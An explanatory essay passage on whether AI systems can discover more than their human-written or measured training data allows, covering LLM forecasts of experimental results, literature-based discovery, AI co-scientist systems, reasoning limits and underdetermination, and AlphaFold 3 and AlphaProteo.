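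This is the best evidence that a model trained only by imitation can beat specialists at something scientists care about. Models straight out of pretraining did better than versions tuned for conversation. The models had apparently gained the useful knowledge in pretraining, and the tuning made it harder to get at. But choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting what an experiment will find.

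*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 imitate the participants, then compared its answers across conditions to predict each experiment's effects. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. However, GPT-4 usually overestimated the size of the effects.

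Physics, chemistry and biology have proved harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions drawn from experiments published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others ask for an explanation or a number. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 14% and 26%, while human experts scored about 20%. Some models did slightly better than the experts, but not well enough to be much use in planning research.

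The experts' one clear advantage was that they could judge when their answers were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence. In the neuroscience test, by contrast, models were more often right when the gap in surprise between the two abstracts was larger. The tasks were different, but a model's internal probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't.

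More recent models have some skill at predicting experiments in their own field. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score, then compared the predictions with the actual results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its *R*² was 0.49, meaning that its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing its top-ranked idea would give √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available, with both gains measured from the average idea.

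All five models underestimated large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in social science. Bansal and colleagues didn't test human researchers on the same ideas, so we can't tell from this result whether the models outdo the people they learned from. The models also do more than imitate people, since developers train them further after pretraining. Claude Opus 5.5 also did better when it reasoned for longer, and its *R*² rose from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest.

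### How far above its teachers?

In the chess experiment, the model trained with the lowest cap was rated 450 to 500 points above the best players in its data. The lead was about 200 points with the middle cap, and there was none with the highest. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point rating lead would take about 93% of the points in a match. But none of the models got much above 1500, which is an ordinary amateur's rating. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have become far stronger than the world champions.

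A vote can only pick moves that a good share of the players already make. It removes their random mistakes without adding ideas they lacked, and Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. If other fields follow the same pattern, imitation will help least when the teachers are top experts, because they make fewer random mistakes and may share more of their blind spots. Dearnaley guesses that models could extrapolate some way past the smartest authors, but that would require a different mechanism, which none of these experiments tests.

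The gains in breadth are much larger. A model trained on simulated experts who each knew 1% of the facts could answer questions about nearly all of them. A real model can likewise answer more legal questions than any cryptographer and more cryptography questions than any lawyer. It may also be able to combine the two fields, as the experimental model combined facts to answer some of the two-fact questions. But someone in the training data already knew each of those facts. Abreu and colleagues' framework excludes "skill discovery", which means acquiring an ability that none of the teachers had.

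## How much can a strong reasoner discover from data that already exist?

The mathematician John von Neumann learned from the same kinds of books, papers and conversations as his colleagues, and he went on to help found game theory and modern computing. In online forums, people who doubt that AI needs superhuman training data often point to scientists like him. Their argument, which we can call the Von Neumann argument, has no single author and no fixed wording. It runs roughly as follows:

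1. The greatest scientists learned from ordinary human data.
2. They made discoveries by extending what they had learned and testing the results against what people already knew.
3. An AI of about their ability could do the same, in many copies that each run much faster than a person thinks.
4. Whatever passed the tests would be new training data, better than anything in the original set, and the next model could learn from it.

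The first step counts against the strictest version of the prior-data claim, because it gives an example of a learner who surpassed his teachers without superhuman texts. This is consistent with Dearnaley's view, since he accepts that models could become smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He disputes how far the fourth step could go.

The third step assumes an AI of about von Neumann's ability, which nobody has built yet. Today's models come close in some respects. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that several models solved Raju's 50 physics problems about as accurately without internet access as with it, so they may already have absorbed much of the literature they needed. But models are still worse at choosing an important question, or noticing when to give up on an approach, than at solving problems like these, which have checkable answers.

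Von Neumann is also a convenient example, because much of his work was mathematics and needed no measurements. The second and fourth steps both depend on a researcher being able to test a new idea against what people already know, and it's less clear that this is possible in medicine and most of physics.

### Discoveries nobody had put together

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson published a hypothesis he had found by reading, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. In this disease, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. About 2,000 papers dealt with the disease, and they linked it to thick blood, platelets that clump together and blood vessels that constrict too readily. About 1,000 other papers dealt with dietary fish oil, and some reported that it improved all three. The two groups of researchers hardly knew of each other's work.

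He called this kind of finding "undiscovered public knowledge", because every piece was in print but nobody had put them together. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes the general method, which is to look for an unreported link between A and C when some papers link A to B and others link B to C.

Reading the literature could not show whether fish oil would help patients. Its effect on their blood might have been too small to matter, or something else in the body might have cancelled it. Researchers at Albany Medical College later ran a controlled trial that supported the hypothesis, but with 32 patients it was too small to settle the question. Swanson reported their conclusion in a 1989 letter, which was that fish oil may help people with Raynaud's tolerate cold and may delay the spasms in their blood vessels.

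Swanson found his example partly by luck. Anyone who applies the method systematically gets far too many candidates. If a disease involves 100 bodily changes, and 100 substances affect each one, there could be 10,000 possible treatments, nearly all of them useless.

Software can help rank such candidates. *Hakken* (2026) cut off scientific knowledge at 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, and had programs rank possible links by how likely they were to appear in later research. The rankings performed well at all four dates. But a program can do well on this test partly by predicting what scientists will choose to study, and a true link that nobody has studied counts as a miss.

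### Two systems that read the literature

Google DeepMind (2026) describes Google's AI co-scientist as a group of language-model agents that generate, debate and revise hypotheses. After a scientist sets the goal, the agents compare their hypotheses in a tournament, which gives each hypothesis a rating like a chess player's. One agent combines the best ideas into new ones, and another summarizes the criticism so that the rest can improve, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. These steps can all happen before anyone does an experiment, so a high rating shows only that a hypothesis did well in comparisons made by language models.

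Laboratory scientists then checked some of the output. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* summarises three cases. In the first, the system suggested existing drugs, alone and in combination, that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. In laboratory tests on cells, some of them selectively killed cancer cells at doses a patient could receive.

The second case was liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Cirrhosis causes more than 1.4 million deaths a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). The system ranked possible drug targets among the proteins that help control which genes a cell uses. Scientists tested them on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and found that acting on some of the targets reduced scarring. Earlier laboratory models of the disease imitated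 the human liver poorly, which had held back drug development, according to PsyPost. Reading the existing papers more carefully would not have solved that problem.

The third case is the best evidence that the system can discover something new by reasoning. Scientists at Imperial College London had worked out how certain bacteria pass genes to one another, which matters for the spread of antibiotic resistance, but had not yet published their findings. The system proposed the same mechanism. It couldn't have read the paper, but it had help from people who knew the question had an interesting answer. They could recognise the right hypothesis only because they had already done the experiments.

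Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, went further by interpreting new results as well as old papers. It searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. Based on the literature, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and it picked drugs that might do this. People ran the tests and, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, confirmed an effect in cells for ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for something else, and found a second candidate called KL001.

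Robin then proposed measuring which genes became more or less active in treated cells. Its analysis of the results pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible explanation and a possible new drug target. Robin could not have found that measurement in the literature, because nobody had made it. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) also reports checks in cells taken directly from human tissue.

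None of these drugs has been shown to help a patient with the disease in question. Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia. Clinical Laboratory International reports that both teams also want better access to negative and unpublished results. If nine laboratories find that a drug doesn't work and don't publish, and a tenth publishes a positive result that arose by chance, a system that uses only journal articles will predict that the drug works.

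### Testing models that don't know the answer

It is hard to test whether a model could have made a famous discovery, because the discovery is usually in its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a fairly small OpenAI model could tell which of two rival explanations, such as Lorentz's ether and Einstein's relativity, reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the descriptions used the ordinary names. When arbitrary labels replaced the names, it scored 48%, no better than guessing.

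The exception was relativity, where the model still chose correctly every time because it could recognise the famous formula under any labels. Memory doesn't explain the whole drop in scores, though, since ordinary names also tell a reader what the quantities mean. The model's score fell from 83% to 25% even on two invented cases that it can't have read about.

One solution is to use discoveries too recent for the model to have seen. In *InquiTree* (2026), every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training data ended than on earlier ones. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct the main hypotheses of 200 papers from October 2025. One model searched 3,035 candidates for the earlier work that had inspired each paper, and another, given the right inspiration, tried to state the hypothesis. The researchers counted 4% of attempts as successes when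 small models did both jobs, and between 13.5% and 21% when stronger models wrote the hypotheses.

Finding the right inspiration seemed to be the main obstacle, as it would be for anyone hoping to repeat Swanson's discovery. The test in *Reconstruction* (2026) makes this easier by giving models the earlier works in a paper's bibliography. But the bibliography is a large hint, because the paper's authors chose it when they already had the idea.

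A cleaner solution is to train a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its training text predates digital computers, so they tested whether it could learn to program from a few examples of Python code. It solved some problems, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

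The writer Robin Sloan tried something closer to Swanson's method by asking talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to the logic of George Boole, the 19th-century mathematician. Talkie answered, "I think not." Claude Shannon showed in the late 1930s that they do, and computer engineers have relied on his result ever since. Sloan admits that this wasn't a fair test, because talkie has no training in reasoning at length before it answers.

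No one has yet run a fair version of Hassabis's Einstein test either. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis tried and failed to get a model limited to early 20th-century knowledge to rediscover relativity and quantum physics. But models of this kind are very weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on 54 billion tokens of text, about 4% as much as Chinchilla had. Only 0.13% of that text came from their collection of Royal Society papers. The model scored 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. A smaller modern model scored 51.6%. If a model can barely answer school science questions, its failure to discover general relativity is almost no evidence about what a strong reasoner could do.

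Later knowledge also leaks into collections of old text. Talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. A single later footnote about curved spacetime could spoil an Einstein test. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT, so better tests should become possible.

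Shalyt and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to test models in invented worlds with unfamiliar laws. If a model can find simple theories there but not in the real world, the problem may be the present state of physics rather than the model. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) reports such a test, in which models explored a simulated world whose physical laws the researchers had altered. GPT-6 Astra identified the laws and supported them with evidence 16.7% of the time, and none of the other models listed ever did both. Claude Opus 5 stated the right laws 16.7% of the time, but without adequate evidence, so its answers were closer to good guesses. These models could also run their own experiments, which a reasoner limited to existing data can't do.

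### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a far stronger claim for reasoning in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, at about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have half a megabyte of data. They spend ten years on it and narrow the explanations to two. The pattern might be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or a description of a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Then a second picture arrives, and it fits only the first explanation.

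Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, he writes, would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But fourteen bits are enough in principle to pick out one of 10,000 equally likely hypotheses, and a webcam produces millions of bits. Those bits help, however, only if they correlate with what the reasoner is trying to learn.

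A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. One reason to agree is that, near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by only about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, but it does mean that the video would give no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

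*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes two limits. One is how much anyone could infer from the data. If I tell you that I have three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. The other is how much a reasoner can infer in a reasonable time. A list of cities and the distances between them contains everything you need to find the shortest round trip, but trying every route between just 20 cities would mean comparing about 60 million billion of them.

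Good software, however, finds the exact shortest route in much larger problems by proving early on that most routes can't be the shortest. Clever methods can therefore move the second limit a long way, but not always. Stephen Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes systems where, even if you know the rules, the only way to find out what happens is to work through every step.

The pseudonymous author mainly argues that a reasoner draws conclusions quickly only by reusing concepts it already has, and that building those concepts takes a lot of data and computation. A commenter objected that AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and reached superhuman strength very quickly. The author replied that it had played millions of games, which is a lot of processing. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence could keep millions of hypotheses in mind at once, and got a similar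 answer, that something has to construct those hypotheses first.

This is a good reply to the webcam claim, which is about a mind that starts with almost no knowledge, but it is a much weaker reply to the Von Neumann argument. A model that has read all of physics doesn't have to invent calculus or work out that the world has three dimensions, because it already has the kind of stored concepts that the author says make fast inference possible.

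### When two theories fit the same data

In Yudkowsky's story, the most brilliant people on Earth argued over two theories for ten years, and only the second picture decided between them. Philosophers call this situation underdetermination, and Bayes' rule shows why more thought may not help. For two theories A and B, the rule is:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

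The left side is the odds of A against B once we have the data. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the probability of the data under A divided by their probability under B. If the data are equally probable under both theories, the second fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose A starts three times as probable as B. After a million observations that both theories predict equally well, A is still three times as probable. One further observation that is 90% likely under A and 10% likely under B raises the odds ninefold, to 27 to 1.

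Thinking can still change the odds between theories before the data are considered, for example by showing that one is simpler or that the other contradicts itself. It can also reveal that old data favor one theory after all, as happened with Mercury's orbit. Before Einstein explained the orbit's unexpected drift, some astronomers attributed it to a hidden planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that an AI trained to reduce its prediction errors would have done the same (reported in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*).

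Bayes' rule gives such an AI a reason to prefer Einstein's theory to a hidden planet. Suppose, for simplicity, that a hidden planet could equally well have caused any whole-number drift in Mercury's orbit from 1 to 100 arcseconds per century. The observed drift of 43 then has a 1% probability under the planet theory. Under general relativity, which allows no other figure, its probability is close to 100%. This observation alone therefore multiplies the odds of general relativity over the planet theory by about 100.

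Astronomers before Einstein had the measurements but could not do this calculation, because nobody had thought of the theory. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. He thinks the hard part was coming up with those assumptions, which Einstein did partly by imagining what a person in free fall would feel. If future models learn to come up with such assumptions, old data could support more discoveries of this kind than we might expect.

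Quantum gravity is harder, because no existing measurement favors one candidate theory over another. The physicist at Science 2.0 points out that even a better candidate from an AI would have to be tested against data that nobody has collected. A strong reasoner could help by looking for an old observation for which the theories predict different results. If there isn't one, it could work out which new observation would distinguish between them.

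### Ten thousand hypotheses and one dataset

Many fast copies of a good scientist would produce a great many hypotheses, and if few of them are true, most of the apparent discoveries could be wrong even under a strict statistical test. Suppose they test 10,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. The test passes 80% of the true ones and 0.1% of the false ones, a much stricter limit on false positives than the 5% that many scientific fields accept. About 8 true hypotheses would pass, along with about 10 of the 9,990 false ones.

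Testing more hypotheses can make this worse, because the most promising ones usually come first. The table uses the same test throughout, with made-up numbers of true hypotheses:

| Hypotheses tested | True among them | True ones that pass | False ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
| 100, chosen carefully | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |

The last row shows why reading the literature first is worthwhile. Careful selection finds only half as many true hypotheses as testing all 10,000, but almost every hypothesis that passes is true. If the co-scientist's debates and tournaments pick out promising ideas even moderately well, each later experiment becomes much more informative.

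New data solve the problem for the longer lists too. If researchers repeat the test on fresh measurements, about 6 of the 8 true hypotheses from the first row pass again, and almost certainly none of the 10 false ones do. Repeating the test on the same data doesn't help, because the chance patterns that let a false hypothesis pass are still there. Having a thousand copies of the model check the result against the same measurements doesn't help either.

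Researchers can partly avoid this by hiding some of their data. In Yudkowsky's story, students see only the first 32 of 256 rows of the picture, build a theory, and then find out how well it predicts the other 224. This works as long as few theories are tested on the hidden rows. If a million copies of an AI each test one, the best score may be due to luck, because the hidden rows have then been searched just like the rest of the data.

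This affects the fourth step of the Von Neumann argument most, because a model trained on everything that passed might base further hypotheses on the falsehoods. Mathematicians avoid the problem because a proof checker accepts almost no false results, however many it examines.

### How far existing data can go

A strong reasoner can make discoveries when all the evidence already exists but is scattered or unexamined. These include links between separate fields, errors in published calculations and unnoticed consequences of accepted theories. It might also find a new theory that explains old records better than the accepted one does. Nobody knows how many such discoveries remain, but Swanson found one through patient library research. No person can read more than a tiny part of what scientists have published since.

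In medicine, reading mostly helps researchers decide what to try next. It might cut 10,000 possible treatments to 20, which could save years of work, but researchers would still have to test which of the 20 help patients. Accurate simulations could replace some of these experiments but not all, because a simulation needs a starting point, and the mutations in a particular tumour, for example, can't be derived from the laws of physics.

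No reasoner can discover facts that people haven't recorded and that don't follow from what they have recorded. Nor can it use existing data to choose between theories that agree on every measurement so far. It can be hard to tell in advance what a reasoner could discover, because a large enough collection of measurements may reveal a great deal about cases that nobody has measured. For example, biologists have collected more than 200,000 protein structures, and models trained on them can now predict the shapes of proteins that no laboratory has examined.

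## What do AlphaFold 3 and AlphaProteo show?

Protein research offers some of the best examples of AI outdoing people without superhuman training data. Google DeepMind worked on both AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins that stick to a chosen target. Both systems learned mainly from measurements of nature.

### Predicting a protein's shape

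A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape is much harder. The protein researcher couteiral recalls in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that finding a shape often took years of laboratory work and millions of dollars. In principle, a computer could find the shape by searching for the arrangement with the lowest energy, but there are far too many arrangements to try, and scientists could calculate their energies only roughly.

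Related protein sequences from different species provide clues to a protein's shape. Suppose two amino acids far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds. If a mutation changes one, the protein may fall apart unless another mutation changes the other to match. The two positions therefore tend to change together across related species, a pattern biologists call coevolution. By comparing thousands of related sequences, biologists can work out which positions probably touch, and so get a rough plan of the shape. They first proposed using coevolution this way in 1994.

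AlphaFold 2 used this clue very well. In a blind test in November 2020, it predicted structures that the organisers had withheld, and its predictions were nearly perfect even for proteins with no close relatives of known shape. Two laboratories compared its predictions with their own measurements and realised that they had misread the measurements. A third had tried for two years without success to work out a structure from its data, then finished in an afternoon by starting from the prediction.

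### How AlphaFold 3 works

AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, including most drugs. The user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain, and the chemical formula of any small molecule as a line of text. AlphaFold 3 also uses related sequences from genetic databases, but it analyzes them much more simply than AlphaFold 2 did.

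AlphaFold 3 then builds a table with an entry for every pair of building blocks, such as two amino acids or an amino acid and one atom of a drug. With 1,000 building blocks, the table has a million entries. A network refines the table in 48 steps, and the last stage uses the result to place the atoms.

That last stage uses diffusion, a technique also common in image generators. The researchers moved the atoms in known structures by random amounts and trained the network to predict their original positions. The network learns local chemistry, such as the distance between neighbouring atoms, from small movements, and the overall arrangement from large ones. To predict a new structure, AlphaFold 3 starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step.

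The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of shapes that laboratories have measured. For training, the researchers used only entries released by the end of September 2021, which let them test the system on later ones.

AlphaFold 3 also trained on predictions from an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to correct a fault in diffusion models. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but a diffusion model tends to predict a neat, plausible one for them. AlphaFold-Multimer usually predicted long, loose loops instead. AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, and made the error far less often. This is a form of distillation, but unusually, the student became more accurate overall than its teacher.

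### Knowing which predictions to trust

A diffusion model produces sharp local detail even when it is very uncertain about where a part belongs, so a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. AlphaFold 3 therefore also estimates the likely size of its errors, both for each atom and for the distances between parts. Abramson and colleagues found that these estimates track its accuracy well, so a biologist can rely on the parts of a prediction with low estimated error and ignore or measure the rest.

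AlphaFold 3 also uses the estimates to choose among its attempts. It normally makes 25 for each structure and keeps the one it rates highest. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the 25 was right would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A random pick would still be right only 10% of the time, so nearly all the benefit depends on recognising the good one. Real attempts are not independent, and for most kinds of molecule, making many more of them brings little improvement. But for antibodies attached to their targets, the top-rated prediction kept improving up to 1,000 separate runs.

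### Accuracy and failures

The main test for small molecules used 428 structures, each of a protein with a small molecule attached. A prediction counted as correct if the molecule's atoms were, on average, within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond. Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version of AlphaFold 3 for this test on structures released by September 2019, so its training data could not have included the answers.

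Older docking programs, such as Vina, fit a molecule into a protein whose shape is already known. In this test they received information from the measured structure, which a scientist studying a new drug wouldn't have. AlphaFold 3 received only the protein's sequence and the molecule's chemical formula, but still did much better. If AlphaFold 3 and Vina were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a trillion tests.

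AlphaFold 3 also beat AlphaFold-Multimer at predicting how proteins attach to one another, with a marked improvement for antibodies. On RNA, it beat the best AI entry in a 2022 competition but did worse than the best team that included human experts. So "superhuman" fits its results on some kinds of molecule better than on others.

Abramson and colleagues list several other weaknesses. In 4.4% of the small-molecule predictions, part of the molecule was the mirror image of the correct structure. Atoms sometimes overlapped, which is physically impossible, and in extreme cases whole protein chains did. The system still invents structure in shapeless regions, though it usually marks these as very uncertain. It also predicts a single static shape, while real proteins move. For example, the protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain drugs attach, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed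 shape in both cases.

A test that couteiral describes suggests a deeper problem. The protein CDK2 holds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, in a pocket. Researchers altered the protein's sequence to remove the parts of the pocket that grip ATP, then used AlphaFold 3 and three similar models to predict the new structure. All four put ATP exactly where it had been. When the researchers instead filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, the models still put ATP there, overlapping other atoms. The models had apparently learned where proteins of this family hold ATP without learning why.

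### How AlphaProteo designs a protein

AlphaProteo takes the shape of a target protein from the user and designs a new protein to attach to it. The user can also mark the spot where it should attach. Such proteins, called binders, can block a virus or switch off a signal that helps a tumour grow. Earlier methods based on physical energy calculations generally succeeded with fewer than 1% of their designs, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*.

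*De novo design of high-affinity protein binders with AlphaProteo* (Zambaldi, La and colleagues, 2024) describes a generative model that proposes many binders, each with a sequence and a shape, and a filter that then predicts which will work. The generative model learned from the Protein Data Bank and from structures that AlphaFold had predicted. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (2024) gives the number of predicted structures as more than 100 million.

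For each of eight targets, the researchers put the filter's favourites on the surface of yeast cells, added the target protein and measured whether it stuck. They then measured the strength of the best binders as a dissociation constant, *K*, in nanomoles per litre (nM). A lower *K* means a tighter grip. If the target is present at concentration *T*, the share of binder molecules holding a target molecule is

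*T* / (*T* + *K*)

AlphaProteo's best binder for IL-7RA, a receptor on immune cells, had a *K* of 0.082 nM, while the best earlier design's was 3 nM. With the target at 1 nM, about 92% of the new binder's molecules would be attached to it, compared with 25% of the earlier design's.

| Target | Designs tested | Share that bound | Best earlier share | AlphaProteo's best *K* (nM) | Best earlier *K* (nM) |
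|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BHRF1 (Epstein-Barr virus) | 94 | 88% | 18% | 8.5 | 58 |
| VEGF-A (blood vessel growth) | 94 | 33% | none | 0.48 | none |
| IL-7RA (immune cells) | 94 | 25% | 17% | 0.082 | 3 |
| PD-L1 (cancer) | 159 | 15% | 13% | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| IL-17A (inflammation) | 63 | 14% | 0.02% | 8.4 | 47 |
| Coronavirus spike | 172 | 12% | 1.6% | 26 | 100 |
| TrkA (pain) | 131 | 9% | 0.07% | 0.96 | 370 |
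| TNFα (inflammation) | 54 | 0% | none | none | none |

The earlier *K* values are for computer designs that had not been improved in the laboratory. Laboratories can improve a binder by mutating it and keeping the best versions, over several rounds. AlphaProteo's designs bound more tightly than binders improved this way on four targets, but not on the coronavirus spike or IL-17A. For IL-17A, laboratory improvement had produced a binder with a *K* of 0.01 nM, which binds 840 times as tightly as AlphaProteo's best design.

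Some of the comparisons are less direct than they look in the table. Zambaldi and colleagues tested designs from RFdiffusion, the leading rival, in their own laboratory for three targets, but most of the other earlier figures come from published studies that used different methods. They had used the spike protein, PD-L1 and TrkA while developing AlphaProteo, so its success rates on those proteins may be inflated. For BHRF1, IL-7RA, VEGF-A and IL-17A, they needed only one round of testing.

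The AlphaProteo team chose TNFα last, as a deliberately hard target. The target site is flat and attracts water, which makes it difficult for a binder to attach. AlphaProteo's computer checks had predicted that almost no design would work, and none of the 54 did. In a sample of 200 other proteins, the same checks suggested that 80% would be easier to design binders for than IL-17A, the hardest target for which AlphaProteo found binders. Nobody has confirmed that estimate in the laboratory.

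Research groups at the Francis Crick Institute in London tested some of the binders further. One reduced VEGF-A's signal in human cells, and others stopped the coronavirus from infecting monkey cells.

### Later binder designers

AlphaProteo's results soon became a benchmark, and *Latent-X* (2025) compared its own laboratory results with them. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) describes a free tool that uses AlphaFold 2, a structure predictor, to design new proteins. Between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target.

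*SeedProteo* (2026), from ByteDance, reports that 70% to 80% of its designs bound to two medically important targets, some with a *K* well below 1 nM. It also produced designs for TNFα that passed its computer checks, but those checks can't show whether the designs bind.

*ProteoCraft* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a structure predictor to suggest which amino acids to change, then runs a full prediction on each new sequence to see whether the change helped. It separates these steps because a search that simply follows the predictor's suggestions can exploit its mistakes. In the laboratory, 82.9% of its designs for the protein PD-L1 bound to it, compared with 15% of AlphaProteo's. Its best binder was weaker, however, with a dissociation constant of 0.879 nM compared with AlphaProteo's 0.18 nM.

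Structure predictors are still imperfect at identifying which designs will bind. *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (Kim, Myaskovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaFold 3's rankings with laboratory results for 3,760 designs. On a scale where 1 means that every real binder ranks above every failure, a typical score was 0.54. Adding two more structure predictors and several physical measures raised it only to 0.60. In the same study, a language-model agent helped run a design campaign against an enzyme involved in disease. With a fixed amount of computing, a scientist working with the agent raised the share of designs that passed the computer checks from 5.06% to 9.33%. Laboratory tests found strong binders among them.

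Even designing a protein that folds properly on its own can fail. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* gathered 614 designs from 11 studies and found that 269 met all the laboratory criteria. Most of the failed designs clumped together or didn't dissolve.

### Did these systems need superhuman data?

AlphaFold and AlphaProteo count strongly against the idea that a superhuman author must write the training data first. Nobody can read a list of several hundred amino acids and write down where every atom will go, but the training data already existed, and producing it didn't require that ability. Each entry in the Protein Data Bank pairs a sequence with a shape that scientists measured, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope. The gene databases hold millions more sequences, full of coevolutionary patterns that nobody could have found by eye.

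A defender of the prior-data claim could reply that AlphaFold did learn from superhuman examples, because the measured shapes were already better than any human prediction. This reply relies on the weaker version of the claim, which requires only training examples better than the learner's own output. AlphaFold had such examples because laboratories had spent decades collecting them, but physicists have no similar archive of correct theories of quantum gravity.

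The systems are also very narrow. AlphaFold 3 can't read a paper, question a measurement or decide which protein is worth studying. A chemistry student might avoid its mistakes with the altered CDK2 pocket by thinking about what holds ATP in place. The Von Neumann argument is about what a general reasoner would discover, which a specialised network can't show. Such a network can show only that old measurements contained more information than people had extracted from them.

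AlphaProteo goes further beyond its training data, because it designs proteins that have never existed. Before it, nobody had published a computer-designed binder for VEGF-A. But people chose the targets, and its designers needed the yeast tests to learn which binders worked. Even after filtering, 91% of the binders AlphaProteo proposed for TrkA failed, so a later model trained on all of them without those tests would have learned mostly from failures. An analysis that couteiral cites also found that similarity to structures already in the Protein Data Bank best predicted success in binder-design competitions.

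### One model's predictions, another model's data

AlphaProteo had more than 400 predicted structures to learn from for every measured one in the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind's choice to include so many suggests that predictions are useful as training data. But the company withheld training details for commercial and biosecurity reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much the predictions helped.

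More direct evidence comes from predicting which human proteins attach to one another. *A dataset for predicting protein-protein interactions in humans* describes a system trained partly on contacts between parts of proteins, which the researchers took from 200 million predicted structures. This and other improvements made their method four times as good as before. They then screened about 190 million pairs of human proteins and found 17,849 that probably interact, including 3,631 that no experiment had detected.

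The researchers estimate that 90% of the 17,849 pairs are real, so about 1,800 are probably false. The errors may well be more common among the new pairs, since no experiment supports them. If all the errors were among the new pairs, about half of those pairs would be false. Even then, the list would be a very good place to start, because a biologist who tested random pairs would find far fewer real ones.

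These predictions contained information beyond what the model had already learned. For each one, AlphaFold combined what it had learned from measured structures with the sequences of another natural protein and its relatives. The sequences supplied the new information, and the predictions put it in a form the next model could use. AlphaFold 3's training on loose loops was more limited, since it mainly taught the system to copy a useful behavior.

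### Has progress slowed since AlphaFold 2?

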